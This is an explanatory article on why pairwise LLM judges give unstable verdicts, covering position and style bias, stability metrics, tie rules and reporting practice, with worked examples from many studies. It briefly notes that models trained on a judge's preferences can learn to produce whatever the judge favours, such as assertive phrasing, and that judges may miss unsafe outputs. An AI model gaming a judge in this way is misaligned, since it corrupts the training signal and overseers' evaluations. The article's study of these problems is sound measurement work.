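# Handling unstable pairwise judgements from LLM judges: tie rules, panels of judges and human review

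## What a pairwise LLM judge does and why its verdicts change

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other systems. Evaluators use LLM judges because human readers are slow and expensive. In pairwise judging, an evaluator gives the judge one request and two responses, usually from different systems, and asks which response is better. The judge's verdict is either that one response is better or that they tie. Evaluators combine hundreds or thousands of these verdicts into a win rate or a ranking. However, a verdict can depend on things unrelated to the quality of the responses, such as which one came first in the prompt.

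*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and was the first systematic study of it. The paper compared GPT-4's verdicts with votes from two groups of people. Experts, mostly graduate students, voted on answers to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and members of the public voted on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous systems and pick the better reply. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The 85% figure excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 picked a different winner when the order of the answers was swapped. If those pairs are kept and counted as ties, agreement falls to 66%. The paper recommended asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and recording a win only when the same response wins both times. Evaluators still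 follow that advice or some variant of it.

### From a prompt to a ranking

The MT-Bench prompt is still a fair example of what a judge reads. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and warns against letting the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names influence the result. The question and the two answers follow. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for its verdict. The warning about order has little effect. In a test with deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs when the order was swapped.

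Evaluators change this template, and their changes affect how instability appears. Some prompts offer no tie, so a judge facing two equal responses has to pick one. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only for responses that are "truly indistinguishable" and asks for a confidence rating. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has the judge rate both responses side by side from 1 to 9. For mathematics, including a reference answer in the prompt helps considerably. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately.

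Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes a single judgement as a random draw. The inputs are a question $q$, two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, a prompt template $p$, and settings $\theta$, which include the judge model, the order of the responses and the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is). The output is a verdict. This notation separates the two responses to $q$, which the evaluator wants to learn about, from $p$ and $\theta$, which the evaluator happened to choose. A verdict is unstable when it changes with $p$ or $\theta$.

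Turning verdicts into a win rate takes one step. Give a system 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and take the mean. A system with 110 wins, 30 ties and 60 losses over 200 prompts has a win rate of (110 + 15)/200 = 0.625. To rank more than two systems, evaluators often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

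For two systems alone, a win rate of 0.625 corresponds to strengths about 0.51 apart.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 systems on 750 prompts. Judging every pair took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while comparing each system with one fixed opponent, the baseline, took 16,500. Many benchmarks therefore use a baseline. For instance, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 systems that GPT-4 judged on a five-level scale against an early version of GPT-4.

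### Scoring each response alone

The main alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one response and gives it a number. The number of judgements grows with the number of systems instead of the number of pairs, and there is no order to swap. Zheng and colleagues expected that scores might miss small differences between responses and might shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

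One weakness of pairwise judging is that it magnifies any differences between the responses. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the response that a judge had rejected, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% when the judge scored each response separately. They also built pairs of equal quality, in which both responses followed every formatting instruction. Four open-weight judges declared a tie on 2% to 7% of these pairs when comparing the responses, but gave both the same score on 85% to 93% when scoring them separately.

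Some of that steadiness may reflect a lack of sensitivity. Equal scores are right for equally good responses, but a judge that often gives equal scores will also miss small real differences. Scores also vary by chance. In Yagubyan's data, a single score on a ten-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the average gap between the two competing responses was under 0.4 points. Choosing between scores and pairwise comparisons therefore trades one kind of error for another, and evaluators who need to separate close competitors mostly stay with pairs.

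### Five changes that can alter the result

An order flip occurs when the judge prefers a different response after the same two appear in the opposite order. A repeat flip occurs when it prefers a different response on an identical second request. Three further changes belong on the list, and each has a recorded example:

- Order: comparing two answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first the more detailed one, as Zheng and colleagues show.
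- Repetition: Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, put 500 comparisons to GPT-6 Luna three times, in both orders each time, and on about a fifth of them the three results were not all the same.
- Prompt wording: when Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.
- Judge model or version: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two models from one company, agreed on the majority verdict for 22 of Yagubyan's 29 questions.
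- Baseline: with the same judge throughout, Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a ranking that correlated with the human one at 0.58 when every system faced Qwen3 32B, and at 0.32 when every system faced o3. (The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones.)

Some of the five changes may have come from chance rather than the change in wording. Yagubyan ran each prompt 20 times per question, and when the judge is close to evenly split on a question, the majority of 20 runs can change by chance alone.

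Changing the baseline alters which pairs the judge sees but, unlike the other items on the list, leaves the verdict on each pair unchanged. A very strong baseline wastes comparisons. The model o3 beat all the other systems on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts give no information about how the others rank among themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that changing the baseline had about as large an effect as changing the judge. Verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the order of two systems may depend on which third system they both faced.

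### Random variation and systematic bias

Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses with probability 0.6 on each call, independently. A majority of 11 calls is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 calls about 98%. Now suppose the probability is 0.4, because the worse response has some feature the judge favours. The majority of 101 calls is then wrong about 98% of the time. Repeating the call averages out random variation, so the majority converges on the response the judge tends to pick, even if that response is worse.

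Order flips are mostly systematic. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) separated random variation from the effect of order by repeating a sample of questions three times in the same order before measuring the effect of a swap. It concluded that random variation does not explain the order effect in capable judges. A judge can give the same verdict every time a question is repeated and still be biased, as it would if it always chose the first response. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found this pattern most clearly in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated questions. Yet over pairs shown in both orders, where each position should win half the time, the first position's share of wins was off by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

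Reducing a bias takes a different kind of call. Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for one position, because each response appears equally often in each. It does not cancel a preference for a feature of the response itself, such as formatting, which stays the same when the order changes. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, and a position bias of at most 0.04. Swapping the order also doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own responses. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Using a judge from another model family may help with this, but that judge will have its own preferences.

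### What counts as a correct verdict

Evaluators need a reference to call a verdict wrong, and they use two kinds. One is a checkable result, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. The other is human preference, as in the MT-Bench votes. People disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge cannot match every human vote, and a mismatch on one pair is weak evidence about whether the judge or the human was mistaken.

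A judge can agree well with human preferences but poorly with objectively correct labels. Norman and colleagues ranked their judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance $p_e$: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels. Its rank on MT-Bench would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for grading mathematics.

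A judge can be stable without being correct in either sense. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result on every comparison they repeated, but its kappa with the human votes was only 0.30. The sample excluded human ties, so every tie from the judge counted as a disagreement, which lowered kappa somewhat, but 0.30 is still far from 1. The failure is easier to see when answers can be checked. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem about a bookstore purchase whose correct total is 280 dollars, with one answer of 115 and another of 295. GPT-4 chose 295 and reached the same wrong total in its own working, although it got 280 when it solved the problem without seeing the two answers.

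### Single verdicts and whole rankings

Agreement at the verdict level concerns single pairs of responses, while agreement at the system level concerns which system is better overall. A judge can be wrong about many pairs and still identify the better system, because scattered errors on different prompts may cancel. A consistent bias towards one system does not cancel, and even a modest one can change the winner. Suppose system X gives the better response on 60% of prompts, and the judge is right on a random 70% of prompts. X's expected win rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The judge still favours X, but X's margin over 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the evaluator needs about six times as many prompts to detect it. Now suppose the judge also chooses system Y's response on one prompt in ten solely because of its style. X's expected win rate falls to 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486, and the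 judge favours Y.

Han and Kim compared five judges with humans on both single verdicts and rankings, using 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Kappa with the human votes was low for all five judges, from 0.05 to 0.30. Their rankings ranged from close to the human ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.89 for two judges) to almost unrelated to it (0.17 for GPT-6 Luna). Han and Kim had preregistered a test of the common expectation that rankings hold up even where single verdicts do not. It required a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found weaker agreement on marketing ideas, with rank correlations with human panels typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

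Arena's own automated scores do much better, with a rank correlation above 0.98 with live human voting on models released after April 2026. They come from a model that Arena trained on millions of its users' votes and that scores each response separately, so the result is weak evidence about an off-the-shelf judge with a prompt. Neither these scores nor human voting can distinguish systems within five points of each other. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that which judges perform best depends on whether they are tested on single pairs or on system rankings, so the test should match the intended use.

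### Where verdicts go

Unstable verdicts may make two close competitors on a leaderboard trade places when the evaluator reruns the benchmark or updates the judge, but a system far ahead of the rest will stay ahead despite a good deal of noise. Arena suggests using its automated scores to shortlist models before a full human evaluation. Shortlisting can tolerate some misplacement in the middle of the table.

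Bias does more harm when judges' preferences are used to train models. Developers use these preferences to decide which responses a model should learn to produce, and Arena reported in November 2026 that it had trained models with a reward from agents that operate an application and assess it. Random flips in the training signal waste data, but a consistent preference does more damage because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge prefers. Tripathi and colleagues warn that assertive phrasing could raise a weaker response's standing in this way.

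There is less evidence on safety evaluation. Zheng and colleagues largely set safety aside in 2023. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that judges can react to reordering and miss unsafe outputs. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that training a judge to have a different character shifted its scores on identical stories, which is a problem for plans to have AI models supervise other models. Averaging helps less here than on a leaderboard. A few bad verdicts barely change a win rate over a thousand prompts, but they can make an evaluator miss the one rare harmful response they are looking for. If the judge catches the harm in one order and misses it in the other, recording a tie hides the case that most needed human review.

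## Measuring how stable a judge is

An evaluator measures a judge's stability by repeating a comparison, either unchanged or with one thing changed, and counting how often the verdict changes. Each of the usual measures is incomplete, and several are easy to misread.

### Repeating the same question

The repeat flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict on a pair. If $N$ runs give $n_A$ verdicts for response A, $n_B$ for response B and $n_{tie}$ ties,

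$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}.$$

A judge that picks A in 43 of 50 runs and B in the other 7 has a flip rate of 14%. The chance that two new runs disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

The flip rate also doesn't reflect how the minority verdicts divide. Outcome entropy, $H = -\sum_o p_o \log_2 p_o$, does. It is 0 bits when every run gives the same verdict and 1.58 bits when A, B and tie are equally common. Splits of 60/40/0 and 60/20/20 both have a flip rate of 40%, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. The three raw counts are more informative than either summary, because entropy is the same whether the 40% in a 60/40/0 split went to the opposing response or to a tie, although only the former reverses the result.

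Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict was a tie, with 44% of runs. A rate that high is possible only because a tie is a third outcome. The per-question rates imply that two fresh runs of the same judge would disagree about 18% of the time. Yagubyan chose the pairs to be close (their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), so these figures are for difficult comparisons.

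Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs to see how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. Probability theory predicts this slow improvement. If a judge picks one response 55% of the time, an evaluator needs about 270 runs for a 95% chance that the majority picks that response. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, not accuracy.

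Setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. But a more stable judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open-weight models on checking summaries for factual errors. With random sampling switched off, all three did slightly worse against human labels than an average sampled run, and 1.4 to 3 points worse than the majority vote of three sampled runs.

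### Separating order from chance

Order-consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same outcome in both orders. To compute it, the evaluator must convert "first" and "second" into the names of the responses, because a judge that answers "first" both times has picked a different response each time.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. The outcome changed on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These rates include pairs where the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so they are higher than the rate of outright order flips. Larger and newer judges are also affected. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertisements, eight judges had a mean error rate of 31% under the swap,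 and the best had 24%.

Feng and colleagues present these rates as evidence of position bias, but one call per order can't separate order from chance. A judge with no order preference at all, which picks response X 80% of the time however the pair is arranged, will contradict itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of swaps. Two calls in each order solve the problem. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when X comes second, with no ties. Write $D_{swap}$ for the chance that two calls in opposite orders disagree, and $D_{same}$ for the chance that two calls in the same order disagree, averaged over the two orders. Then

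$$D_{swap} - D_{same} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, calls in opposite orders disagree 50% of the time and calls in the same order disagree 34% of the time. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 shift that order causes.

Yagubyan's 13.6% mixes the two effects because the order of the responses was random from run to run. In the example just given, random ordering would produce X in 70% of runs and a flip rate of 30%, which doesn't show how much of the flipping came from order. Yagubyan also uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote. GPT-4o-mini gave A the majority on 72% of questions, which Yagubyan reports as first-position bias but acknowledges might be the model's preference for its own writing. At temperature 0, one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's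 hardware and software, but a judge that always chose the first response would also have a flip rate of 50% if the order was still random.

In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested each order of the responses separately, running three unnamed models 12 times per order on five datasets at a temperature of 0.1. For at least 93% of pairs in every dataset, the verdict was the same all 12 times in at least one order. Their explanation is that the verdict stays the same when the response a judge likes better is also in the position it favours, but may waver in the other order, where the two preferences conflict. A repeat test in a single order can therefore make the same judge look perfectly steady or erratic, depending on which order the evaluator used.

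### The direction of the order preference

Shi and colleagues report three measures for 15 judges. Repetition stability is the average share of runs that give the most common verdict, or one minus the mean flip rate. Position consistency is order-consistency. Preference fairness records which position gains from the inconsistent pairs. Their formula for it looks complicated but reduces to

$$PF = \frac{r - f}{n},$$

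where $r$ is the number of inconsistent pairs that favour the second position, $f$ the number that favour the first, and $n$ the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second). The table gives results for five of the judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench: stability | consistency | fairness | DevBench: stability | consistency | fairness |
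|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The stability scores look high partly because their minimum is high. With three runs per question and no tie option, the lowest possible score on MT-Bench was 0.67, and a coin toss would average 0.75. A score of 0.96 means that about 12% of questions split two to one. Changing the order of the responses still caused far more inconsistency than repeating the same comparison. Claude 3 Haiku was the extreme case, with inconsistent verdicts on 77% of DevBench pairs, nearly always in favour of the second response. Evaluators should also count unusable outputs, because in the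 same study Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest consistency on DevBench, 0.92, but 96% of its outputs there were errors.

The position a judge favours can change from one task to another. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that when GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts compared for readability, but 3% of the time on student essays. Opposite preferences can also cancel out within one dataset. In a dataset of user preferences, one model in Vardasbi and colleagues' study was order-consistent on 37% of pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and favoured the second on 33%, so its preference fairness would be close to zero.

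It is therefore better to report the full breakdown of outcomes across the two orders, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) does for 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts depended almost wholly on order, since it chose the same position twice on 58 pairs and the same answer twice on the other 2. Qwen2.5-32B chose the same position twice on only 5 pairs. Most of its inconsistent verdicts came from the 21 pairs where it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

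Usami and colleagues also gave each judge a simple test, showing it two identical copies of a text, which should always produce a tie. Llama-3.1-8B passed on all 40 non-empty texts, so passing is no evidence that a judge will ignore the order of two texts when their wording differs.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges, or a judge and a human, give the same verdict. The agreement expected by chance depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 pairs, with no ties. If each picks response A 80 times, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, and Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each picks A 50 times, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6.

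Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, a raw agreement of 76%. GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 21 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, so chance would give 51% agreement, which makes kappa 0.51.

A low kappa can mislead too. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), which used three models to label the structure of arguments, found that chance correction lowered agreement scores most for the kinds of text where one label dominated, although raw agreement was highest there. The same would happen in a comparison where one system is much better than the other. Unweighted kappa also treats a switch from A to a tie the same as a switch from A to B. Judges that share a bias will agree more often, which raises kappa without making them more accurate.

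Raw agreement and kappa should be calculated on the same pairs. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with humans on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance probably explains only part of it, because their raw figure excludes pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Chance correction could account for that whole difference only if chance agreement were 69%, but chance agreement is 50% when verdicts are evenly split and there are no ties.

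Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters or runs, and it copes with missing verdicts. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so a switch from A to a tie can count for less than a switch from A to B. Haldar and Hockenmaier used this version to compare three runs of the same judge on MT-Bench. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of cases. In their early tests, adding runs made no significant difference to alpha. Extra runs measure a judge's reliability more precisely but do not change it.

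### Scores and the intraclass correlation

For judges that give scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{within}$ is the variance across repeated scores of the same item. Yagubyan used ICC(2,1), a version that also counts a shift in the average score between runs as error, and got 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

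The ICC depends on the items as much as on the judge. Across both of Yagubyan's judges, the variance was about 0.36 within items and 0.44 between them, which gives an ICC of 0.55. If the responses had been twice as spread out in quality, the variance between items would have been about 1.78 and the ICC 0.83, with the same noise in the judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the problem with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists and made errors on 4.7% of items. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In a simulation with the error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient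 with the spread of the items and the coefficient's value on correct labels.

A high ICC across runs doesn't mean a judge will agree with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ICC of 0.977 over three runs at temperature 0, but alpha between the study's two judges was 0.627.

### Why flip rates from different sets of pairs don't compare

GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on 76% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' study and on 45% of pairs of research proposals in *Ideation Arena* (2026). The studies used different prompts, but their comparisons also differed in difficulty, which alone can produce a gap this large.

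If a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, it picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their strengths. Two runs then disagree with probability $2\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is 47% for a gap of 0.5 and 9% for a gap of 3. The overall disagreement rate is therefore 36% on a test set with 70% close pairs (gap 0.5) and 30% far ones (gap 3), but 20% if the proportions are reversed. A fixed preference for one position also affects close pairs more, since it can overturn a small difference in quality but not a large one.

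Feng and colleagues tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of pairs with inconsistent outcomes rose from 7% in the easy version to 25% in the hard version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat. Human inconsistency rose from 15% to 33%. A different person judged each order, so the human figures include disagreement between people and aren't directly comparable with the models' figures.

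Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, but the way they measured the gap partly guarantees that result. They estimated the gap from the judge's own win rates and counted inconsistent pairs as ties, so a judge that is inconsistent on every pair will show a gap of zero.

Brocai and Becker avoided this by using human ratings to measure the gap between texts. Six judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with each pair presented in both orders. For readability, GPT-5.4-mini was order-consistent on 66% of the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% of the quarter with the widest gaps. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings of the texts correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

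Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. This may be because, under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by $|\Delta|$, so a mistake on a far pair is stronger evidence against the true ranking than a mistake on a close one.

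Twelve data points from six small judges are weak evidence for a precise correlation, and both datasets come from schools. The result also applies less to a leaderboard of leading models, where most pairs are close and the evaluator wants to tell the models apart. It is still a good reason to check where the flips occur before rejecting a judge for a high overall flip rate.

### What to report

An evaluator who publishes results from a pairwise judge should give readers these figures:

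- The judge's exact version, prompt and temperature, whether it could declare a tie, and the share of unusable outputs.
- The number of pairs and how the evaluator chose them.
- The rate of disagreement between calls in the same order and between calls in opposite orders, from at least two calls in each order on a sample of pairs.
- The share of pairs on which the judge chose the same response twice, the first position twice, the second position twice, a tie twice, or a tie in one order only.
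- Those same rates for close and far pairs separately. Where no human ranking exists, Brocai and Becker suggest asking annotators how close each pair is or using disagreement between annotators, though neither method has had much testing.
- Raw agreement with human labels, next to kappa or alpha on the same pairs, with each rater's totals for A, B and tie.
- Confidence intervals that treat the question as the unit. Fifty calls about one question are not 50 independent observations, and counting them as such makes the intervals far too narrow.

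## Tie rules for verdicts that change with the order

When a judge's verdict changes after the two responses are swapped, evaluators usually record a tie. Other rules exist, and the choice of rule can change a system's win rate by several points even with the same judge and responses.

### The standard procedure

In full, the rule that Zheng and colleagues recommended has four steps:

1. Ask the judge to compare the two responses with A first, then ask again in a separate call with B first.
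2. Translate each verdict from a position into a response, A or B.
3. If both verdicts favour the same response, record a win for it.
4. Otherwise, record a tie and give each system half a point.

If the prompt doesn't allow ties, this produces the same win rate as averaging the two calls, because a win and a loss average to half a point. If the prompt does allow ties, step 4 treats three situations the same way: two declared ties, different winners in the two orders, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other. The last is weak evidence for the response that won, and averaging would give that response 0.75 points instead of 0.5. The difference matters for a judge like Qwen2.5-32B, whose inconsistent verdicts in Usami and colleagues' test were mostly of this kind. An unusable output in one order is a missing verdict, so the evaluator should repeat the call instead of recording a tie.

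Zheng and colleagues called this rule conservative. For large test sets, they also mentioned an option that uses less compute, judging each pair once in a randomly chosen order.

### One example under every rule

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each with one from system A and one from system B, and sees every pair in both orders. A wins 45 pairs in both orders and B wins 25 in both orders. On the other 30, the judge picks whichever response comes first.

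Two of the rules need more detail about those 30 pairs. Suppose that on 18 of them the judge picks A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second. On the other 12, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.05. In every case the judge is more likely to pick the response that comes first.

| Rule | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order only, A always first | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
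| One order only, B always first | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% |
| One order per pair, chosen at random | about 60 | about 40 | 0 | 60% on average |
| Both orders, flips recorded as ties | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60% |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 45 | 25 | none | 64.3% |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63% |
| Majority of four calls, two per order | about 54 | about 31.5 | about 14.5 | 61.3% on average |
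| Flips reported separately | 45 | 25 | 30 set aside | 64.3% of stable pairs, 45% to 75% of all pairs |

Running a single fixed order is the worst choice, because the order alone determines which system wins. A random order gives the right result on average, but chance decides the 30 order-dependent pairs, which adds a standard deviation of 2.7 points to the win rate. Recording those pairs as ties gives the same 60% without that extra noise. It takes twice as many calls per pair, but it also shows how many pairs depend on the order.

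### Dropping the pairs that flip

Dropping the flips raises A's win rate because A won most of the stable pairs. In general, it divides a system's margin over 50% by the share of pairs that remain, so here a margin of 10 points becomes 10/0.7, or 14.3 points.

Dropping contradictory verdicts therefore makes judges that flip often look more accurate than they are. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters choose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. Human assessors had graded one passage in each pair higher than the other. The models had to pick one, and the researchers counted a contradiction between the two orders as a tie. On the 2019 test set, Qwen-3-8B was right in both orders on 50.6% of pairs, wrong in both on 4.0%, and contradicted itself on 45.4%. Llama-3.2-3B was right in both on 57.6%,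 wrong in both on 10.4%, and contradicted itself on 32.0%. With the contradictions dropped, Qwen's accuracy is 92.7% and Llama's is 84.7%. With half a point for each contradiction, both score between 73% and 74%.

Dropping unstable verdicts also distorts comparisons between systems, because verdicts flip more often between close competitors. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write research proposals from 200 small groups of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 cases and lost 38, with 72 unresolved. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, it won 180 and lost 4, with 16 unresolved. If each unresolved case counts as half a win, GPT-5.2's win rate is 63% against Claude and 94% against DeepSeek. Dropping those cases raises the rates to 70% and 98%. An evaluator comparing the two margins would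 then overestimate GPT-5.2's lead over Claude.

### Reporting order-sensitive pairs separately

Wang, Yuan and colleagues reported the unresolved pairs as a separate result. They combined ("folded") the 2,400 verdicts into 1,200 outcomes, of which 950 were stable and 250 order-sensitive. They used only the stable pairs to rank the models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2.

They then checked whether the other 250 comparisons could change the ranking. Counting them all as ties left it the same. When they instead gave each comparison to whichever model would most upset the ranking, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each pair could reverse. For example, if Claude had won all 72 of its unresolved comparisons with GPT-5.2, it would have led by 110 to 90.

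This worst-case check is the most useful part of the method because it needs no assumption about what a flip means. In the 100-pair example, it puts A's win rate between 45% and 75%, so the verdicts alone don't guarantee that A is better. However, the range is often too wide to decide a close comparison, and the unresolved pairs rarely all favour one side.

Under their scheme, a pair counts as order-sensitive if the judge returns a tie in at least one order, even if it returns a tie in both. Pairs tied in both orders have consistent verdicts and belong in a separate category.

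### Averaging probabilities before choosing a winner

Many models can output a probability for each possible verdict. An evaluator can average these across the two orders before picking a winner, which takes into account how strongly the judge leaned each time. On the 18 pairs where A's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, the average is 0.625, so A wins. On the 12 pairs where they are 0.70 and 0.05, the average is 0.375, so B wins.

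*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a verdict with the usual practice of choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and ties counted as half a point, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. Both methods give the same verdict when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs where they disagreed. The probabilities for those pairs evidently still held information about which response was better.

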